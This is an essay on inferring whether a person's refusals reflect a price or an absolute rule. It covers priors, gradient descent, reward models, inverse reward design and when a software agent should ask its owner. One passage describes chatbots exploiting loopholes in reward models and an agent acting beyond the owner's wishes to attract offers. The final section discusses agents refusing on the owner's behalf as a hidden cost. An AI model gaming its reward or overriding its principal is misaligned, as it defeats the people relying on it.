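Other remedies give other prices. *An investigation of penalization and data augmentation to improve convergence* reports that David Firth's correction always produces finite estimates. For Ana, it amounts to adding half an acceptance and half a refusal to her record, which gives a price of about $404,000. *Finite Sample Rates for Logistic Regression with Small Noise or Few Samples* instead limits the size of the weights to a finite number, which can be arbitrarily large. A larger c always fits Ana's letters better,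 so the estimate would equal the limit. If an engineer set the limit at 50, the agent would sell for $10 million, but at 500 it would refuse.

### One best value or an average over many

The λc²/2 term has the same effect as a bell-shaped prior for c, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1/√λ. When λ is 0.0001, the standard deviation is 100 points, or $10 million, so the prior puts a 16% chance on the plot being worth more than $10 million. The best single value is only 10.2 because the prior is highest near zero and a c only a little above 1 is enough to explain the refusals.

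A learner can keep that prior and average its predictions over every value of c that the letters do not rule out. It then predicts a sale at $10 million with a probability of about 67%, whereas the learner that uses the best value is almost certain of a sale. Both have the same model, data and stated prior, so an engineer who reports only the prior omits whether the learner averages or uses the best value, which changes the prediction.

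Averaging makes the tail of the prior important again. In 2008, Andrew Gelman and colleagues recommended a Cauchy prior, which has much heavier tails than the bell curve, as a default for logistic regression. Ghosh and colleagues prove that under this prior a weight has no finite average if its input alone separates the data. The plot's constant worth c separates Ana's record by itself, so a learner with a Cauchy prior would have no average price to report.

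The learner could still make a prediction. With a scale of 10 points, the Cauchy prior gives a 92% chance of a sale at $10 million, while a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 makes a sale nearly certain. Ghosh and colleagues recommend lighter tails, partly because heavy ones produced enormous weights and slow computation. In their tests on two medical datasets, the bell curve gave more reasonable weights and predicted about as well. That is a good argument for lighter tails when new patients resemble the old ones. For Ana, lighter tails would almost exclude prices above $10 million because they are inconvenient to compute with.

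### When training supplies the prior

An engineer might leave out regularisation and train the program for a fixed time. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly to improve the fit. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) prove in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that on separated data the weights grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps.

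If c starts at zero and each step is a tenth of the slope, c is about 1 + ln t after t steps. The inferred price is $790,000 after 1,000 steps and $1.48 million after a million, and it would reach $10 million after about 10⁴³. *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion* warns that estimates from separated data can vary considerably between software programs because their stopping rules differ. Two engineers could therefore report different prices for Ana's plot only because their programs stopped at different points. Checking the learner against further refusals of $100,000 would not help them decide when to stop, since those refusals also fit better as c grows.

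All the fitted learners so far expect a sale at $10 million unless someone chooses an extreme setting. They agree because the engineer fixed the value of money at one point per $100,000. Suppose the learner must find that value too, and let its score for refusing an offer be

w × (m / 100,000) + b.

If Ana likes money, w should be negative, because a larger offer should make refusal less attractive. But every letter offers $100,000, so w and b have the same effect on the fit, and gradient descent raises them together. Starting from zero, both are 0.5 after one step. Half of the score for refusing $100,000 now comes from the size of the offer, so the score rises with larger offers. For $10 million it is 50.5, and the learner predicts with near certainty that Ana will refuse.

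More training does not correct this. Soudry and colleagues show that the direction of the weights approaches that of the smallest weights that fit every example with a set margin. For Ana, those weights minimise w² + b² while keeping w + b at 1 or more, so w and b are equal. Even if the engineer starts with w at −1, so that money is attractive, two training steps make w positive.

Forbidding positive values of w seems reasonable, since hardly anyone dislikes being offered more, but if w starts at zero it then stays there, and the learner predicts the same refusal at every price. Subtracting the average offer from each offer, a common step before fitting, has the same result because every offer becomes zero. Changing the training method may also change the answer. Soudry and colleagues note that their result is specific to gradient descent and that popular alternatives such as Adam change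 it.

A learner needs to know how Ana values both money and the plot, but it can't learn either from her letters. Her spending on other things could help show how she values money. Without such evidence, an engineer who fixes the value of money in advance largely determines the learner's prediction.

### Continuing the value of money past $100,000

Even an engineer who knows what $100,000 is worth to Ana has to choose how the value of money changes above that amount. The next table combines the three fitted values of c with three curves for the value of money, each of which values $100,000 at one point. The second curve is the earlier logarithmic formula for someone with $50,000, rescaled. The third is 2m / (m + 100,000), which levels off at two points.

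| Value of money | Chance of a sale at $10 million, λ = 1 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every dollar counts the same | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Logarithmic | 93% | 22% | 0.5% |
| Levels off | 44% | 1.6% | 0.03% |

Within each column, the three learners give Ana's letters exactly the same probability. Weaker regularisation barely changes the prediction under the linear curve, where every dollar counts the same, but it reverses the prediction under the logarithmic curve. An engineer who varied λ only under the linear curve would wrongly conclude that the prediction did not depend on the prior.

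A neural network can learn almost any curve inside the range of its training data without being given one in advance, but its predictions outside that range depend heavily on its design. Many networks consist of units called ReLUs, which turn negative inputs into zero and pass positive ones on unchanged. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that the predictions of simple ReLU networks quickly became straight lines along any direction from the origin outside the training data. The networks failed to continue curves such as square roots, even when they had learned them well inside the range.

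If an agent uses a ReLU network to value money, the network's output is made of finitely many straight pieces, and the last piece continues forever. If that piece slopes upwards, a large enough sum will outweigh any finite score for the plot, but if it is flat or slopes downwards, there may be no such sum. The slope may depend on a few offers near the top of the observed range or, if all the offers were the same, on the network's starting weights.

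Xu and colleagues prove that a network can continue a straight line correctly if its training data cover every direction. In their experiments, errors were much larger when one input never changed, as in Ana's letters, or when some inputs were always on one side of zero. Their main theorem concerns very wide two-layer networks that learn to predict numbers, so it doesn't directly cover a network that learns from refusals. But they saw the same straight-line behaviour in networks of various depths and widths.

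Tanh, another common unit, always outputs a value between −1 and 1. If all of a network's hidden units are tanh, its output must eventually level off, so it can represent a person whom no sum would persuade. Xu and colleagues found that tanh networks extrapolate well when the true curve is also a tanh curve and the training range is wide enough, but not for other curves. An engineer who chooses between these units for speed or accuracy on ordinary offers may also be deciding whether the agent can refuse every price.

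### Reward models away from their training data

Companies that build chatbots face a version of this problem. They often train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses, then train the chatbot to produce responses that the model scores highly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that this can fail because the chatbot may find styles or loopholes that were rare in the comparisons, where the data hardly constrain the scores. High accuracy on held-out comparisons does not rule this out. Ana's agent could have the same problem before the eleventh buyer appears. If it maximises a score that rises with money, it has a reason to advertise the plot and attract offers unlike any in her letters.

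*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) reports training simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets and testing them all on one dataset to measure how well they transfer. Models trained on two of the datasets learned fairly large differences in reward, but their training comparisons had weak links to those in the test, and they did worse than a model trained on a third dataset.

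Suppose Ana had refused to exchange the plot for a villa, and had once chosen the villa over $10 million. A model with a single score for each outcome would link these choices, putting the plot above the villa and the villa above $10 million. It would therefore predict that she refuses the eleventh buyer, even if nobody had ever offered her that trade. The prediction assumes that her preferences form a consistent ranking, and it could fail if she objects specifically to taking cash for a grave.

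*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) compares single-score models with more general ones that learn each pair separately. General models can represent people who prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, but they cannot pool information across pairs. In an example where a single score does describe the preferences, the bound on the general model's error is larger by a factor of about √K, where K is the number of responses. A general model would treat Ana's choice between the plot and $10 million as a new question, which is more cautious but gives the buyer no basis for predicting her answer.

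How a model learns its rewards also matters, even when the comparisons stay the same. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) surveys evidence that reward models often do badly outside their training data. Engineers can train a chatbot directly on comparisons, which gives it an implicit reward, or train a separate reward model. In one set of experiments, the models with implicit rewards transferred worse to responses from another chatbot, with accuracy falling by up to 7%. The survey also reports that scores vary much more for unfamiliar data than for familiar data. An engineer might use this variation to detect that a model is outside its range, but not to find the right answer.

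*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tested strong models that learned from a weaker model's preference labels. Some seemed successful on familiar data but failed on other preference datasets. Transfer improved when the researchers discouraged large changes to the strong model's earlier representation of text. Keeping the model close to that representation is also a prior, and perhaps a useful one, since a model trained on text about families and graves can draw on more than ten letters. But its prediction for $10 million would then depend more on what other people have written than on anything Ana did.

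These tests all involve new topics, styles or sources of responses. None measures how well a reward model predicts a trade at 100 times the highest price in its data, so they show that transfer can fail but not how often it would fail for Ana.

### Learners with a built-in order of priority

An engineer who thinks Ana's refusal may be absolute can use a model that is able to represent one. Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, developed a method called LORI, which learns several reward functions and their order of priority from choices. The first reward decides unless the difference is too small to matter, in which case the choice passes to the second. The probability that reward i favours option A over option B is

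1 / (1 + e^(−α × (difference in reward i − ε))),

where a larger α means less noise, and ε is the difference that has to be exceeded for A to have a better than even chance. The probability that the choice passes on is whatever remains after subtracting the chances that reward i favours A or B.

Hüyük and colleagues tested LORI on simulated cancer treatment. The simulated experts first wanted a patient's average white blood cell count to be at least five, and then wanted the tumour to be as small as possible. After learning from 1,000 comparisons, LORI predicted 92.4% of new ones correctly, compared with 89.1% for T-REX, a method that learns one reward function. When the experts instead used a single weighted sum, the two methods did about equally well, at 96.9% and 97.0%.

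LORI may have done better in the first test because its reward functions could level off, as the true value of the blood count did above five, rather than because it put goals in order of priority. The T-REX reward was a plain weighted sum. A single reward with a very large weight on blood count up to five, and none beyond it, might have closed much of the gap. Kohli and Jedidi's theorem gives a reason to expect this, since large enough weights can imitate a dictionary rule over a limited range. The test shows that LORI can recover the structure the researchers put into the simulation, but it is weaker evidence that no single reward function could have made the same predictions.

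### Livers and the price of urgency

Hüyük and colleagues also applied LORI to US liver transplant records covering 4,070 patients and about 2.45 million comparisons between patients who could have received the same organ. They measured need by how long a patient would survive without a transplant, and benefit by how many days a transplant would add. Need came first in the LORI results, and they conclude that no difference in benefit can outweigh a difference in need of more than 65 days. T-REX instead gave a constant exchange rate, with 1.6 days of benefit making up for one day of need.

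This sounds like absolute refusal, but the fitted numbers do not quite support it. The first reward function is

0.0001 × benefit + 0.0139 × need,

so benefit still counts a little, at a rate of 139 days to one. With the fitted ε of 0.8944, a patient whose need is 70 days less could still be the more likely choice if the transplant would give them about 790 more days than the other patient. The published weights are rounded, so that figure is rough. But in the fitted model, a large enough benefit can outweigh a difference in need of more than 65 days.

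The main support for the order of priority in these data comes from outside knowledge. The American allocation system offers livers according to a score for how sick patients are, and doctors may turn down an offer to wait for a liver that would benefit their patient more. This makes a need-first rule believable whichever model fits better. Similarly, a written cemetery rule against sales, or a religious teaching that Ana follows, could make it believable that her refusals are absolute.

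Some patterns of choice would be evidence against every model that gives each option a single score. Suppose Ana prefers the nearer of two plots unless their distances differ by less than a mile, in which case she takes the cheaper one. Plot A is next door and costs $3,000, plot B is 0.8 miles away and costs $2,000, and plot C is 1.6 miles away and costs $1,000. She prefers B to A and C to B, but also A to C. No single score can produce this cycle, but an order of priority with a threshold can. The cycle would show only that she ignores small differences in distance, and she might still accept a plot two miles away if she were paid $1 million.

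### Constraints that have a price

Bayesian methods can also infer directly whether a rule exists. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) infers whether each feature of a situation is a constraint, along with a weight for how bad a violation is. The constraints are soft, so breaking one subtracts a finite amount from the reward. If Ana's agent used this method and became 99% sure that there was a constraint against selling, it could still sell for $10 million if the weight was less than the value of the money.

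The weight is hard to learn from a preference ranking. In one experiment, a simulated agent had to reach a goal while avoiding two regions, which carried true penalties of 10 and 100 points. An expert sorted examples of its routes into good, bad and very bad. The method correctly identified both regions as constraints, but it needed more information to estimate how much worse the second one was. The estimates improved significantly when Papadimitriou and Brown had the expert specify that the gap between bad and very bad routes was about four times the gap between good and bad ones.

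Like the sorting without the extra statement, Ana's letters rank keeping the plot above selling it for $100,000 but don't show by how much. Asking her to compare losing the plot with other losses could help set the weight. The method also learned from examples of bad routes that entered the forbidden regions, but Ana has never sold a plot, so her choices provide no comparable example.

### What a preference for simplicity would favour

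When several rewards explain the same behaviour, engineers often choose the simplest. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, say that there is generally no agreement on how to choose one. They look for rewards that change as rarely as possible over time, or that use as few features as possible, citing Occam's razor. They also describe an older approach that chooses the reward under which the observed choice beats the next-best alternative by the widest margin. For Ana, that approach would give the plot the highest score the engineer allows, while regularisation would pull the score towards zero.

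Whether a refusal is simpler than a price depends on the language of the model. "Ana never sells" seems simpler than "Ana sells above $250,000" because it contains no number. But if an agent already scores everything in points, a price only requires giving the plot a number, such as 2.5 points, while a refusal requires a new kind of rule that makes an exception to the scoring. When comparing models of laptop buyers, Kohli and Jedidi favoured lexicographic rules if the fit was similar, because they treated the weighted sum as the more flexible model. In LORI, one reward function is a special case of two, so the same preference for the less flexible model would favour a single score and a finite price.

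Simplicity is clearer when expressed in probabilities. A hypothesis that allows many prices spreads its predictions over many possible answers, while absolute refusal predicts a refusal every time. The two learners that start with a 20% prior for absolute refusal already reflect this difference in the probabilities they give to a refusal of $100,000. That refusal multiplies the odds of absolute refusal by 10 when high prices are rare and by 1.26 when they are common. A further bonus for simplicity would mean raising the 20% prior, which the engineer has to choose before reading Ana's letters.

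## Reporting and acting on an unresolved refusal

If the eleventh buyer hires an analyst, she can tell him what the ten letters rule out and how much of any forecast for $10 million comes from her own assumptions, but she can't tell him whether Ana has a price. Ana's software agent has a harder job because it has to answer the buyer while that question is still open.

### What to report

The analyst should first report the highest offer Ana has refused, because that figure requires the fewest assumptions. If the analyst also gives a tighter bound, the same sentence should state the assumption behind it. The analyst should also make forecasts under several priors, including at least one that allows absolute refusal and at least one that makes very high prices common, and report the offer at which the forecasts start to differ.

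The table gives the chance of a sale, after the ten refusals, under the four priors from the previous section.

| Prior | $100,000 | $200,000 | $1 million | $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana has a price, high prices rare | 0% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| 20% chance of absolute refusal, high prices rare | 0% | 14% | 26% | 28% |
| Ana has a price, high prices common | 0% | 7% | 21% | 37% |
| 20% chance of absolute refusal, high prices common | 0% | 5% | 16% | 28% |

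The average of the last column, 48%, depends on which four priors the analyst happened to pick, so it does not measure uncertainty about Ana. A short report could read as follows.

> Ana has refused $100,000 for her family's grave plot ten times, from ten buyers who wanted it for the same purpose. She has accepted no offer, and we know of none above $100,000. If she makes no mistakes and her attachment to the plot has not changed, she has either a price above $100,000 or no price. If she makes mistakes as the soft-optimal model describes, and a unit of noise is worth $10,000 to her, any price she has is at least $111,000, with 95% confidence. Nothing in her letters supports the $10,000 figure. Under all four of our priors, we predict that she would refuse another $100,000. The four forecasts are 10 percentage points apart by about $112,000, and at $10 million the chance of a sale ranges from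 28% to 99%, depending on the prior. We would learn more from her answer to a believable offer of $10 million than from any number of further refusals at $100,000.

Anyone acting on the report also needs to know how large a loss a mistake could cause. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that most reward-learning methods pick an arbitrary reward function that fits the data and use it as if it were the true one, without estimating the resulting loss. They would instead calculate the largest loss an action could cause under any reward function that fits. If even the best action could lose too much, the remedy is to collect more data or, failing that, to accept a weaker guarantee.

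### The cost of each mistake

Ana's agent could mistakenly sell a plot she would have kept or refuse an offer she would have accepted. Suppose the offer is $10 million, her price is either $250,000 or $50 million, and every dollar is worth the same to her. If her price is $250,000, refusing costs her $9.75 million. If it is $50 million, selling costs her $40 million.

Let p be the probability that Ana would refuse, S the loss from a wrong sale and R the loss from a wrong refusal. Holding back is better when

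p × S > (1 − p) × R, or equivalently p > R / (S + R).

With these losses, the agent should hold back if it thinks the chance that Ana would refuse is more than 20%. In the next table, R stays at $9.75 million and S varies.

| Loss from a wrong sale | Hold back if the chance of refusal is above | Number of the four priors under which the agent holds back |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 91% | 0 |
| $10 million | 49% | 3 |
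| $40 million | 20% | 3 |
| $1 billion | 0.97% | 4 |

These figures assume that the offer is gone once the agent refuses it. If the buyer would wait a month, holding back costs only a month's interest. At 5% a year, that is about $41,000 on $9.75 million. The threshold for a $40 million loss then falls from 20% to 0.1%, so even an agent that gives a sale a 99% chance should wait.

### When one possible price is infinite

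If an engineer represents absolute refusal as an infinite price, S is infinite and the threshold is zero. The agent then holds back at any nonzero chance of absolute refusal, whether it is one in a trillion or 99%. Evidence can change the agent's decision only by reducing that chance to exactly zero.

An average price can be infinite even when every possible price is finite, as with the fat-tailed survey answers. Ana's average price is infinite under the first prior in the table, so an agent that compared offers with that average would refuse $10 million even though it was 99% confident that she would accept.

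The agent can't use expected loss to choose between the two actions if both could cause an infinite loss. Suppose there is some chance that Ana would never give up the plot, and some chance that she would never give up the money because her daughter needs treatment. Selling and refusing then both have an infinite expected loss, so the agent can't rank them.

The usual remedy is to cap the rewards. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) explain in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* that the reward functions that fit a person's behaviour have no upper limit, so neither worst-case planning nor equal-weight averaging works without a cap. A common choice is to limit every reward to between −1 and 1 and weight the remaining reward functions equally. Equal weights, however, make some behaviour likelier than other behaviour before any data arrive. If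 Ana could take one offer now or wait and choose between two others, this method would predict that she waits, because the better of two unknown outcomes tends to beat a single one. Lazzati and Metelli remove this bias by adjusting the weights so that every fixed plan of behaviour starts out equally likely, but their method still requires a cap.

In Ana's case, the choice of cap can determine whether the agent sells. The chance of absolute refusal after the letters is 71% under the second prior in the table. If the engineer counts absolute refusal and every price above $13 million as $13 million, Ana's average price is about $9.5 million and the agent sells. With a cap of $14 million, the average is about $10.2 million and the agent refuses, but the letters give no reason to prefer either cap.

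The engineer could instead forbid a sale whenever the chance of absolute refusal exceeds, say, 50%. This constraint ignores how bad a wrong sale would be, so the calculation involves no infinite number. But it would forbid the sale under only one of the two priors that allow absolute refusal, even though both give the same forecast for $10 million. It makes more sense to apply the threshold to the chance that Ana would refuse this particular offer. The engineer still has to choose the threshold, and the only obvious way to do so is to compare finite losses, as above. And if the threshold applies to each decision separately, a series of risks can each fall below it while their combined risk exceeds it, as in Huemer's argument.

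### Inverse reward design

Planning for the worst plausible reward is an alternative to averaging. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) developed a well-known version for robots whose designers forget something. In its example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She writes a reward function and checks it on maps containing only dirt, grass and targets. The robot later encounters lava, for which she never chose a score.

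The method treats Alice's reward function as evidence about what she wants, and not as a definition of it. It first assumes that she tends to write functions that work well on her training maps. The probability that she writes a particular function is proportional to

e^(β × the true reward that the robot would earn with it on the training maps),

where a larger β means a more skilful designer. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the function she wrote to the rewards she might have intended. A reward function that heavily penalises lava leads to the same behaviour on lava-free maps as one that ignores it. Alice's choice therefore supports both equally, and the robot stays uncertain about lava.

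Finally, the robot draws a sample of reward functions that Alice might have intended and picks the route whose lowest score across the sample is highest. Suppose that crossing a square of lava saves 4 points of walking, and that the sample scores lava at −10, 0 or +10 with equal probability. The average score for lava is 0, so a robot that planned on averages would cross. This robot takes the detour, because crossing would be 6 points worse if lava scores −10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that planning on the average is the same as planning with one averaged reward function, which discards the uncertainty that the method is meant to estimate.

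In tests of the method on simulated maps with 5% lava, the robot reliably avoided the lava when its sensors identified each type of terrain. It did nearly as well with raw sensor readings, but all the methods did much worse when the reward depended on a classifier trained only on dirt, grass and targets.

Ana's letters are like the lava-free maps, and $10 million is like the lava. But applying the method to her requires an engineer to choose a reference point for the scores. Suppose the plot is worth either 2 or 500 points and $10 million is worth 100. If the reference point is keeping the plot, selling gains 98 points or loses 400, so the cautious agent keeps it. If the reference point is selling, keeping the plot loses 98 or gains 400, so the cautious agent sells. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed this problem and tried several reference points. Typical behaviour on the training maps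 worked best, but they expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

The robust method that Lazzati and Metelli propose avoids the problem when the task is to choose an action, because it compares each action with the best one available under the same reward function. Selling could lose Ana 400 points and keeping the plot could lose her 98, so the agent keeps it. The decision also depends on the cap. If her price could be anything from $100,000 up to the cap, refusing could cost her almost $9.9 million, and selling could cost her the cap minus $10 million. The agent sells if the cap is below about $19.9 million, however likely the highest prices are.

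Engineers can also use this kind of comparison while training an agent. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) gives the example of a mouse in a maze where the cheese is nearly always in one corner. Ordinary training can produce a mouse that runs to the corner and ignores the cheese, because mazes that reveal the mistake are rare. Choosing training mazes where the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible result was more robust in the paper's experiments, though it sometimes failed. This method requires mazes that reveal the mistake and a reliable reward signal in them. An engineer can easily simulate a $10 million offer, but a reliable reward signal also depends on knowing the right answer to the offer, which only Ana can supply.

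### Asking Ana

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that follow-up questions to the designer would be key. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) show why in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, using the example of a program that buys flights. Its designer penalises stopovers but forgets to penalise overnight flights, because the program never chose one in training. The program cannot work out from her reward function how much she dislikes overnight flights, so it asks her to choose between reward functions that lead to different second-best flights. In simulations, asking about small sets of options gave better results than the original method after as few as five questions. A formula, rather than people, supplied the answers in these simulations.

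In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) had 14 robotics experts write reward functions for a simulated car that had to change lanes. The resulting cars broke fewer driving rules when the program chose the test scenes it expected to learn most from than when it chose random scenes or the most crowded ones. Some useful scenes looked easy, including a nearly empty road on which the car crashed. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) direct a robot's questions at whatever its earlier lessons covered badly. In simulation, this beat a standard method by up to 30.8% when there were few questions. In a study with users, explaining what each question was about also helped.

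Good questions cannot make up for a model that is unable to represent the answer. In the simulations in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), a flexible model kept improving with more questions, while a linear one stopped improving with more than 10% of its preference predictions still wrong. If Ana's agent assumes that everyone has a price, her answers can only raise its estimate of hers. An agent that chooses its questions badly might also keep asking Ana about $100,000 without learning anything. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an earlier method that can keep asking about the same uninformative situation forever.

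Suppose a wrong sale loses $40 million and a wrong refusal loses $9.75 million. An agent that sees a 99% chance that Ana would accept the offer would sell, at an expected cost of $400,000. One that sees a 37% chance would refuse, at an expected cost of $3.6 million. Calling Ana to ask would avoid either cost if her reply is honest and correct. The agent should ask about the actual offer when it arrives, because people change their minds about what they said they would never do.

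Her reply should also be binding. Suppose the agent instead treats it as evidence and assumes she answers wrongly 10% of the time. If the agent initially puts the chance that she would refuse at 1%, her saying no raises it only to 8%. This is below the 20% threshold, so the agent would sell her family's grave after she had told it not to.

An agent that asks about everything is of little use, so it needs a rule for when to ask. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can consult a mentor and must avoid irreparable mistakes. They prove that, in general, such an agent must either ask constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. If the mentor's way of deciding comes from a family simple enough to learn, the agent can ask less and less often while its extra risk compared with the mentor approaches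 zero.

Both results assume that an action the mentor approves in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes the resulting rule, which is to act alone in familiar situations and ask the mentor in unfamiliar ones. Ana's agent could refuse $95,000 without calling her, but it should call her about an offer of $10 million.

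### The case against caution by default

Refusing the $10 million when Ana can't be reached may not be the safe choice. If her price is $250,000, the refusal costs her $9.75 million, which she might have wanted badly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their cautious robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, and would walk around an unexpected pot of gold as readily as lava. Refusing on Ana's behalf may well be the same mistake.

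Refusing isn't always the cautious action. If the cemetery is about to take back every plot without payment, an agent that refuses to sell loses both the plot and the money. He and Dragan give a similar reason for not making their driving rules absolute constraints. Braking hard is normally bad driving, but is justified when there is an accident ahead.

A rule against taking any risk with the plot would forbid every option the agent has, as Huemer's objection implies. Even paying the cemetery's annual fee online carries a small chance that the payment doesn't arrive and Ana loses the plot, and not paying is riskier. An agent that gives the plot a finite value can weigh one risk against the other.

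Excessive caution is also hard to notice. Ana would soon find out that her agent had sold the grave, but she might never hear about an offer it had turned down. The agent should therefore regularly send her a list of the offers it has refused, with the buyers' names, so that she can contact any of them while the offer is still open.
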